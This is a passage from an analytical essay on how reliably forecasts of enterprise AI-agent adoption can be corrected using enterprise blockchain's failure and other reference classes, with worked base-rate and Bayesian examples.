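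| Unnamed, reported by Lee | Coding agents make 20% of public commits | End of 2026 | Not stated | Yes | 19.4% of pull requests in August |
| Deloitte | Agent market of $8.5 billion | 2026 | Combines seven unnamed reports | No | Probably too low |
| Forrester | Companies delay 25% of planned AI spending | End of 2026 | For clients only | No | Probably too high |
| Gartner | Companies cancel over 40% of agent projects | End of 2027 | None | Not as worded | None |
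| IDC | Half of enterprises use agents to "redefine" collaboration | 2027 | None | No | None |
| Gartner | Agents make 15% of daily work decisions | 2028 | None | No | None |
| Murphy and colleagues | AI assists 18% of US work hours | 2030 | Median of expert forecasts | Yes | 6.3% in May 2026 |

Only two of the eight name something that outsiders can count.

### Whether the errors run one way

Forecasts by the heads of AI companies have mostly been too early. The AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a website that grades well-known predictions, had settled five of its eleven by September 2026 and marked four as missed. One of the misses was a January 2025 prediction by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year. Another was that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. By late 2026 AI did write most of the code at the leading AI companies, so that prediction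 may come true late for part of the industry. The website collects the most prominent predictions, which tend to be bold and so are more likely to miss, and its 20% hit rate is therefore weak evidence about the accuracy of forecasts in general.

Sceptics' forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. In April 2025, SiliconANGLE's *The long road to agentic AI* argued that it would not be "the year of the agent", because companies' records were in poor shape, their systems were hard to connect, and nobody had settled who was responsible for an agent's mistakes. Deloitte's *Tech Trends 2026* later reported that 11% of the organisations it surveyed had agents in production. But SiliconANGLE also expected broad deployment to be a few years away, and McKinsey's figure of 40% for large organisations, even if reduced substantially, suggests a faster pace than that.

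Other forecasts were too low. US businesses underestimated their own use of AI by 2.3 points over six months. AI's progress in mathematics came years sooner than the expert panel expected, and Deloitte probably underestimated the money involved. Companies, by contrast, predicted more than twice the job cuts they later reported.

The errors therefore run in different directions. Since 2025, forecasters outside the AI companies have tended to underestimate what AI can do and how much people will pay for it, while executives have overestimated how quickly they would reorganise around it. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split. Experts disagreed much more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI would improve. If AI solved the Riemann hypothesis tomorrow, a panel might raise every forecast of AI's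 abilities and still disagree about its effect on office work.

There are too few results to treat this as a rule, and several share one cause, the unusually fast improvement of models in 2026. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives who expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over three years, after seeing almost no effect in the previous three. Surveying them again in 2029 would be a better test.

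### The same firms on blockchain

Gartner's two forecasts for applications are inconsistent with each other, as were its two 2019 figures for blockchain's business value. It also still publishes good and bad news close together, so enthusiasts and sceptics can both quote it. Two months after the cancellation forecast, Gartner gave a best case of more than $450 billion in agent software revenue by 2035. Its $3.1 trillion forecast for blockchain similarly came with a warning that most existing systems would need replacing.

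Many of the agent forecasts are easier to check than the $3.1 trillion blockchain forecast, which was an undefined sum due in eleven years. They predict shares, with deadlines a few years away, and a share of applications can be counted once someone lists the applications. However, the most recent forecasts are moving back towards distant dates and large totals. Gartner (2026) now predicts that more than 10 billion autonomous agents will "clog public services" by the end of 2030.

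Some forecasts also have conditions that make them hard to prove wrong. In October 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2029 companies would rehire 30% of the employees they had replaced with AI if they didn't overhaul their workforce planning. If companies rehire only 10%, Gartner can say that they overhauled their planning. Deloitte's $45 billion forecast is hard to prove wrong for a similar reason, as were forecasts of the savings that banks "could" make with shared ledgers.

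Deloitte's method has changed more than its wording. Its blockchain figures came from asking executives about their own companies, while its agent market figure comes from other firms' forecasts. Deloitte still surveys executives too, and in its *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), 61% of leaders expected most of their agents to work largely on their own within four years, under human oversight. Deloitte's 2018 respondents were wrong by about fifty percentage points when predicting one year ahead, so a four-year expectation deserves little weight, even though companies have predicted their general use of AI well.

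Forrester predicted a delay in AI spending and a "blockchain winter", and neither seems to have come on schedule. Its doubts about AI's returns could still prove right, as its doubts about blockchain did.

People still repeat forecasts as if they were facts. In January 2026 Gartner forecast that worldwide AI spending would total $2.5 trillion that year. The summary of *From AI disruption to diffusion* (2026), a World Economic Forum article by the head of the online course company Coursera, states that spending "hits $2.5 trillion in 2026". The article appeared on 9 September, almost four months before the year ended.

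Few agent forecasts are revised regularly, as IDC's blockchain figures were, but the Forecasting Research Institute has begun to publish some revisions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* repeats a question about AI's effect on society first asked in the summer of 2025. Forrester's predictions for 2027 are harder to track. IBM's *Predictions 2027* (2026) is a form for requesting them, and its public description lists five subjects, including spending and governance, but gives no figures to check.

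## How far one failed technology can correct a forecast

Gartner, IDC and Deloitte were all too optimistic about enterprise blockchain, and all three now publish forecasts about AI agents. Blockchain is only one case, so it doesn't justify marking the new forecasts down by as much as the old ones missed. Psychologists worked out in the 1970s how forecasters should combine past cases with what they know about the present one.

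### Two ways to make an estimate

In the mid-1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team writing a textbook on decision-making for Israeli schools. Each member wrote down an estimate of how long it would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the most experienced member how similar teams had done. That member recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years. The book took eight years, and the education ministry never used it.

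In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) called the first kind of estimate the inside view because it starts from the details of the project. The outside view starts from how comparable projects turned out. The experienced member had both kinds of knowledge but had still written down an inside-view guess.

Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Intuitive Prediction*, had already described how to combine the two:

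1. Choose a reference class of comparable past cases.
2. Find the average outcome in the class and how widely the outcomes vary.
3. Estimate the case at hand from its own details.
4. Judge how well such estimates have predicted outcomes before, as a correlation *r* between 0 and 1.
5. Move the estimate towards the class average: corrected estimate = average + *r* × (estimate − average).

Suppose a company expects its invoice agent to go live in 8 months, similar projects took 20 months on average, and *r* is 0.25. The corrected estimate is 20 + 0.25 × (8 − 20), or 17 months. The company would keep its estimate of 8 months if its past estimates had always been perfect, and use 20 if they had been worthless.

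Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher, turned the idea into a routine tool for public works. He and two colleagues found in 2002 that rail projects cost about 45% more than planners had estimated. He then helped the British government set standard percentages for planners to add to their estimates. For a railway, they add 40% if they accept an even chance of overspending, and 57% if they want that chance to be no more than one in five.

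Railways suit this method because governments have built many of them and recorded the costs. Office technologies are fewer and less alike, so a forecast about them depends more on the choice of reference class.

### What a single failure is worth

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating a success rate from few cases. After *k* successes in *n* cases, the estimate is

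(*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

The estimate includes one imagined success and one imagined failure, so a forecaster with no cases starts at 1/2. If enterprise blockchain is her only case and counts as a failure, her estimate is 1/3. If she adds eight other technologies, five of which succeeded, she has 5 successes in 9 cases and her estimate is 6/11, or about 55%.

The estimate of 1/3 is also very uncertain. Under the assumptions behind Laplace's rule, there is a 90% chance that the true rate lies between about 3% and 78%. The raw frequency of 0% would be a worse starting point, because a forecaster who starts at zero will stay there whatever she later learns about AI agents.

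Even a weight of 1/3 is too much for blockchain if the forecaster chose it because it failed. A columnist looking for a famous technology that disappointed will find one whether 10% or 90% of technologies succeed, so he learns nothing about the success rate by finding it. The same is true of an enthusiast who looks for a success and finds email.

People argue about forecasting in the same way. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, written to help the foundation decide how far to trust predictions in its grant-making, describes most such arguments as anecdotal. Believers in long-range forecasting cite predictions that look prescient, and skeptics cite embarrassing ones.

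In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch studied why some technologies set off a frenzy among investors. They tried to avoid looking only at bubbles by listing 58 technologies, including some that never had one, and then tested their explanation on 30 more recent technologies. Radio had a boom and bust, and the telephone and television had milder ones. Insulin had none, despite its dramatic effect on sick children. Radio, television and the telephone all became common in homes anyway, so a crash in AI companies' share prices would be weak evidence about whether offices will keep using agents.

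### Lists written before the outcome

To avoid selecting technologies by their outcomes, a forecaster can use every one on a list published before those outcomes were known. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, did this with the 40 "breakthrough technologies" that MIT's *Technology Review* chose in 2001, 2003, 2004 and 2005. The editors predicted that these would "soon have a profound impact on the economy". Funk dropped seven because their names were too vague and looked up sales around 2015 for the rest.

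Only four of the remaining 33 technologies (12%) had sales above $10 billion: data mining, smart power grids, biometrics and distributed storage. Twelve of the 33 (36%) had sales above $1 billion. Funk also found eight technologies with sales above $10 billion that the magazine had never listed, including smartphones, cloud computing and tablet computers.

Funk's sales figures come from market research firms such as Gartner, whose totals for blockchain were hard to trust. His results also depend on when he checked. Natural language processing, the branch of computing that later produced chatbots, was on the 2001 list and looked like a modest success fourteen years later, with sales of only $1–5 billion. A count made today would put it near the top.

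Gartner's "hype cycle" is another ready-made list of technologies. Every year since 1995 the firm has placed new technologies on a curve that rises to a "peak of inflated expectations", drops into a "trough of disillusionment" and climbs gradually to routine use. It put AI agents at the peak in 2025. Blockchain was near the peak in 2016, and so was machine learning, the family of methods behind today's AI models. Grouping every technology near the peak that year would therefore put both in the same class.

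The investor Michael Mullany reviewed the old hype cycle charts in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016). Of the technologies on the first chart, object-oriented programming had become commonplace, "emergent computing" had vanished, and speech recognition had taken decades longer than expected.

The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* extended his work in 2024. The magazine estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the whole cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never come out. If both estimates describe the same technologies, about half of all technologies enter the trough (0.2 ÷ 0.4). The other half either became widely used without a slump or never got far enough to have one.

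Four in ten is a more useful starting point than blockchain alone, but it comes from Gartner's list, which has gaps. Gerard points out that the curve is not based on empirical studies and that some technologies vanish from later charts. A technology that vanishes may have failed, or Gartner may have renamed it or lost interest, so the rate depends partly on how an analyst treats the missing names. The smartphone arrived late on Gartner's chart, in 2006, already on the upward slope without ever having been at a peak. It is also absent from *Technology Review*'s list, which suggests that lists of exciting technologies leave out some of the largest successes.

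### How often dated forecasts came true

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), commissioned by Open Philanthropy, scored 435 dated forecasts from 16 reports, each looking at least ten years ahead. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the date. For a prediction made in 1990 about 2000, that means between 1997 and 2003.

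Of the 128 forecasts about technology, 47 (37%) succeeded. Across all subjects, forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, which is a reason not to assume that every technology forecast should be lowered.

Forecasts that extended a numerical trend succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 16% for forecasts based on expert opinion. But all 61 expert forecasts came from one report, which the RAND Corporation published in 1964. Some of its predictions had already come true, such as the prediction that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type weapon by 1984, when the bazooka dates from 1942. Half of the successful trend forecasts also came from a single report, by NASA. The gap may therefore reflect the quality of the reports more than the methods.

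Experts did better in an earlier study with a different sample. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) also found numerical methods the most accurate, but the events that experts predicted were the most likely to happen eventually. It concluded that experts are best at judging whether something will happen, and numerical methods are best at predicting when. Shorter-term forecasts were more accurate than longer-term ones. Mullins found no such pattern, perhaps because none of her forecasts was short-term.

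Forecast accuracy also depends on the field. Albright's *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002) reviewed 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. A panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts to be good and timely, but about 80% of those in computing and communication. It probably helped that computing power was getting cheaper at a fairly steady pace. The price of a given level of AI performance is also falling fast, which is a reason to give Albright's 80% some weight. But that figure comes from a single book's forecasts, which were more about what machines would do than about how offices would use them.

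Adding blockchain to these records changes very little. One more failure lowers Mullins's rate for technology from 47 in 128 to 47 in 129, a drop of 0.3 percentage points. Blockchain arguably resembles AI agents far more than a 1970s satellite does, but even if it counts as ten failures, the rate falls only to 47 in 138, or 34%. A forecaster who already has a decent reference class should therefore lower its rate by three percentage points at most.

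### How fast earlier technologies spread

Base rates of success don't measure how long success takes. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* reproduces a chart of the share of American households that used various technologies over the past century. Many important ones took decades to reach most homes, though newer ones have tended to spread faster. US Census Bureau figures show how long three of these technologies took to go from about one in six households to about half.

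| Technology | Starting share | Share at about half | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 16% in 1912 | 53% in 1925 | 13 |
| Computers | 15% in 1989 | 51% in 2000 | 11 |
| Internet | 18% in 1997 | 50% in 2001 | 4 |

The internet spread quickly partly because many homes already had a computer and nearly all had a telephone line. Agents have a similar advantage, since companies already own the computers and software that agents use.

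Factories were slower than homes. The first power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery in 1899, and about half only around 1920. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with one large motor that turned the same shafts and belts. The big savings came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, uses factory electrification as the analogy for AI. The factory is probably the better guide for a company that wants to redesign its processes around agents, while the home internet connection is probably the better guide for one that wants an agent to match invoices.

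Gartner (2026) reports that 17% of organisations have deployed AI agents and that more than 60% expect to within two years. If agents spread as fast as home internet, the fastest technology in the table, about a third of organisations would have deployed them in two years and half in four years. Organisations therefore expect much faster adoption.

### A worked correction

Gartner's 17% figure allows a worked forecast of whether at least half of organisations will have deployed AI agents by the end of 2030, as measured by the same survey. That would match the internet's pace. The base rate below comes from the studies, but the likelihood ratios are invented for illustration because nobody has compiled the records needed to calculate them.

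1. **Base rate.** Mullins found that 37% of technology forecasts came true near their dates, and The Economist that about 40% of technologies came out of the trough. The forecaster starts at 40%.
2. **Prior odds.** Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 40% becomes 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.67.
3. **Sellers' revenue is growing fast.** Suppose this was true of 60% of the technologies that succeeded and 20% of those that failed. The likelihood ratio is 3.
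4. **A company can adopt the technology alone.** Suppose this was true of 75% of successes and 50% of failures. The ratio is 1.5.
5. **Use has stalled among smaller organisations.** The share of them scaling agents stayed at 22% for a year. Suppose a stall like this came before 25% of successes and 50% of failures. The ratio is 0.5.
6. **Posterior odds.** 0.67 × 3 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 1.5.
7. **Probability.** 1.5 ÷ (1 + 1.5) = 60%.

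The evidence about agents raises the forecast from 40% to 60%. The next table repeats the calculation with other base rates and with some of the signs left out.

| Base rate | Where it comes from | Without the revenue sign | All three signs | Without the stall among smaller organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | The "95% fail" figure often repeated about blockchain | 4% | 11% | 19% |
| 12% | Funk's technologies with sales above $10 billion | 9% | 23% | 38% |
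| 33% | Blockchain alone, by Laplace's rule | 27% | 53% | 69% |
| 40% | The Economist's technologies that left the trough | 33% | 60% | 75% |
| 80% | Albright's forecasts in computing and communication | 75% | 90% | 95% |

The choice of reference class affects the forecast more than the signs do. With all three signs, the forecast ranges from 11% to 90% depending on the base rate, whereas with a base rate of 40%, it ranges from 33% to 75% depending on the signs.

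The extreme rows have the weakest support. The 5% isn't based on a count of projects, and the 80% comes from a single book. Funk's 12% measures something else, since agents could easily pass $10 billion in sales while most organisations had none. That leaves roughly 50–60% with all three signs. A forecaster who correctly treated blockchain as one case would end up at 53%, only seven points below the answer from the wider class. The large error comes from treating blockchain's failure rate as a law, which gives 11%.

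### Signs that overlap

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each sign adds new information. Suppose the forecaster adds a fourth sign, that AI companies are signing large contracts for computing power, and finds that it also came before 60% of successes and 20% of failures. If she multiplies by 3 again, the odds rise from 1.5 to 4.5 and the probability to 82%.

But companies sign such contracts mostly because their sales are growing, and she has already counted the sales. For the fourth sign, she should look only at technologies whose sellers' revenue was growing fast, and compare how often the contracts appeared among the successes and among the failures. If they appeared in 90% of the successes and 75% of the failures, the ratio is 1.2. The odds then rise to 1.8 and the probability to 64%, a gain of four points instead of the 22 from the careless calculation.

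A forecaster can also count blockchain twice. People noticed that it matters whether a company can adopt a technology alone largely because so many shared ledgers failed. If a forecaster uses blockchain to set both the base rate and the likelihood ratio for a sign like this one, its failure lowers the forecast for every technology and then raises it for any technology unlike blockchain. The forecaster can avoid this by estimating the ratios from other technologies.

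### Electricity, or something faster

No calculation can settle which reference class AI agents belong to, and the best-known dispute about AI's future is largely about this question. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its largest economic effects to take decades. They separate the invention of a method, its conversion into products, early use, and the slow adaptation of organisations and laws, each with its own limit on speed. A better model speeds up the first stage but often not the last. They give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks.

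Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if its abilities keep advancing rapidly, so news about those abilities is weak evidence for or against their view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they were puzzled that readers came round to it after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people. Likewise, the run of mathematical proofs in 2026 doesn't refute it. The guide also cites a 2021 essay in which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described the world of 2026. His predictions about the technology were strikingly accurate, but most of those about its social effects pointed in the wrong direction.

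Their critics have three main objections. One is that AI keeps improving in ways that earlier technologies did not. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI a continuation of past technologies. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* argues that even the Industrial Revolution is too weak a comparison, because people who were outdone by machines at physical work could move to mental work, and it is unclear what they would move to next.

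Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits on AI lie outside the technology. An agent that writes its own connections to old software removes one barrier, but it can't sign a contract, change a law or get fifteen suppliers to agree on a date. They don't think AI that improves itself would remove those limits, though they admit that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if such AI arrives.

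*Lab vs. Life* makes the disagreement easier to test by contrasting AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, with Waymo's driverless cars, which had to learn on real roads. If office work is like chess, AI can improve at it quickly without waiting for anyone, but if it is like driving, each improvement takes time in the real world. Programming looks more like chess because tests can check code within minutes, while dealing with suppliers looks more like driving.

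Critics also point out that one person can start using AI without asking permission, and a great many already have. Epoch AI concludes that people are taking up AI faster than most technologies in history. EconoFact reports that individuals and firms adopted chatbots much faster than earlier waves of computing. Esade's *Has the AI hype peaked?* describes a dip in visits to AI websites in mid-2023 that could have been mistaken for the start of a slump. Researchers suspected that university holidays had caused the dip, and traffic recovered.

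Narayanan and Kapoor answer that "deployment is not diffusion." A company can make a new model available to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many use it, for how long and for what. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose them on any given day.

They especially criticize a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, far sooner than Instagram or Facebook. Social networks grow slowly at first because they are useless until a person's friends join, whereas a chatbot is useful on the first day. That is a fair criticism of the chart, but it also supports part of the critics' case, because AI doesn't need other users to join before it is useful, and shared ledgers never overcame that obstacle.

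The data on working hours partly support both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor cited a finding that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it assisted only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. That share has grown by about a third a year since late 2024, which is fast for a general-purpose technology, but it was still only 6.3% in May 2026.

A forecaster can average the probabilities from the two worldviews without merging their arguments, so she doesn't need the coherent middle position that Narayanan and Kapoor doubt anyone can find. For example, she might give the slow view an 80% chance of being right and the fast view 20%. If the forecast for 2030 has a 40% chance of coming true under the slow view and a 90% chance under the fast view, her answer is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 90%, or 50%.

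### The cost of correcting too much

Narayanan and Kapoor, the leading advocates of slow diffusion, disagree with their critics about whether AI will spread like electricity or much faster. Neither side expects it to follow blockchain's path, and Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI will not become "a niche like crypto that most people can ignore". Someone who discounts AI agents because enterprise blockchain failed is relying on one case to be more pessimistic than either side.

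The Brier score, on which lower is better, can measure the harm from overcorrecting. If the true chance that half of organisations deploy agents by 2030 is 60%, a forecaster who says 60% can expect a score of 0.24. One who says 95% can expect about 0.36, and one who says 10%, because blockchain taught him to distrust hype, can expect 0.49. He would have done better to ignore blockchain and say 50%, for an expected score of 0.25.

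Blockchain can still help forecasters with narrower questions about AI adoption, where both technologies face the same obstacle. TechFinitive's *AI should listen to the lessons of blockchain*, an opinion piece by the consultant Andrej Hájek, describes Australian public agencies that explored ledgers for vehicle registries, driving licences and water management. Only one of the projects survived. Hájek blames most of the failures on the cost of replacing old systems and coordinating dozens of parties.

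Forecasters can also learn from the blockchain applications that survived. The NEXT conference observes that these applications, such as lending programs that sell collateral automatically, carry out transactions whose conditions are all recorded on the ledger. None of them replaced the person who decides whether the transaction should happen. NEXT similarly expects AI to take over tasks that someone can check against a fixed standard, while people remain responsible for hiring decisions and loans. This rule comes from a handful of survivors chosen in hindsight, so it has the same weakness as reasoning from one failure. But it is specific enough to test, for instance by checking whether companies let AI agents match invoices sooner than they let them approve credit.

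Enterprise blockchain does belong in the reference class for one question about AI agents, which is whether many companies' agents will trade with one another under common rules by 2030. Of the seven best-known shared networks in shipping, trade finance and reinsurance, only Komgo and GSBN outlasted the closures of 2022 and 2023. Laplace's rule therefore gives a chance of (2 + 1) ÷ (7 + 2), or one third. The true figure could be well above or below that, because the five closures shared some causes and the seven networks were chosen because they were famous. A fairer count would start from every consortium that announced a network in a given year, such as 2018.
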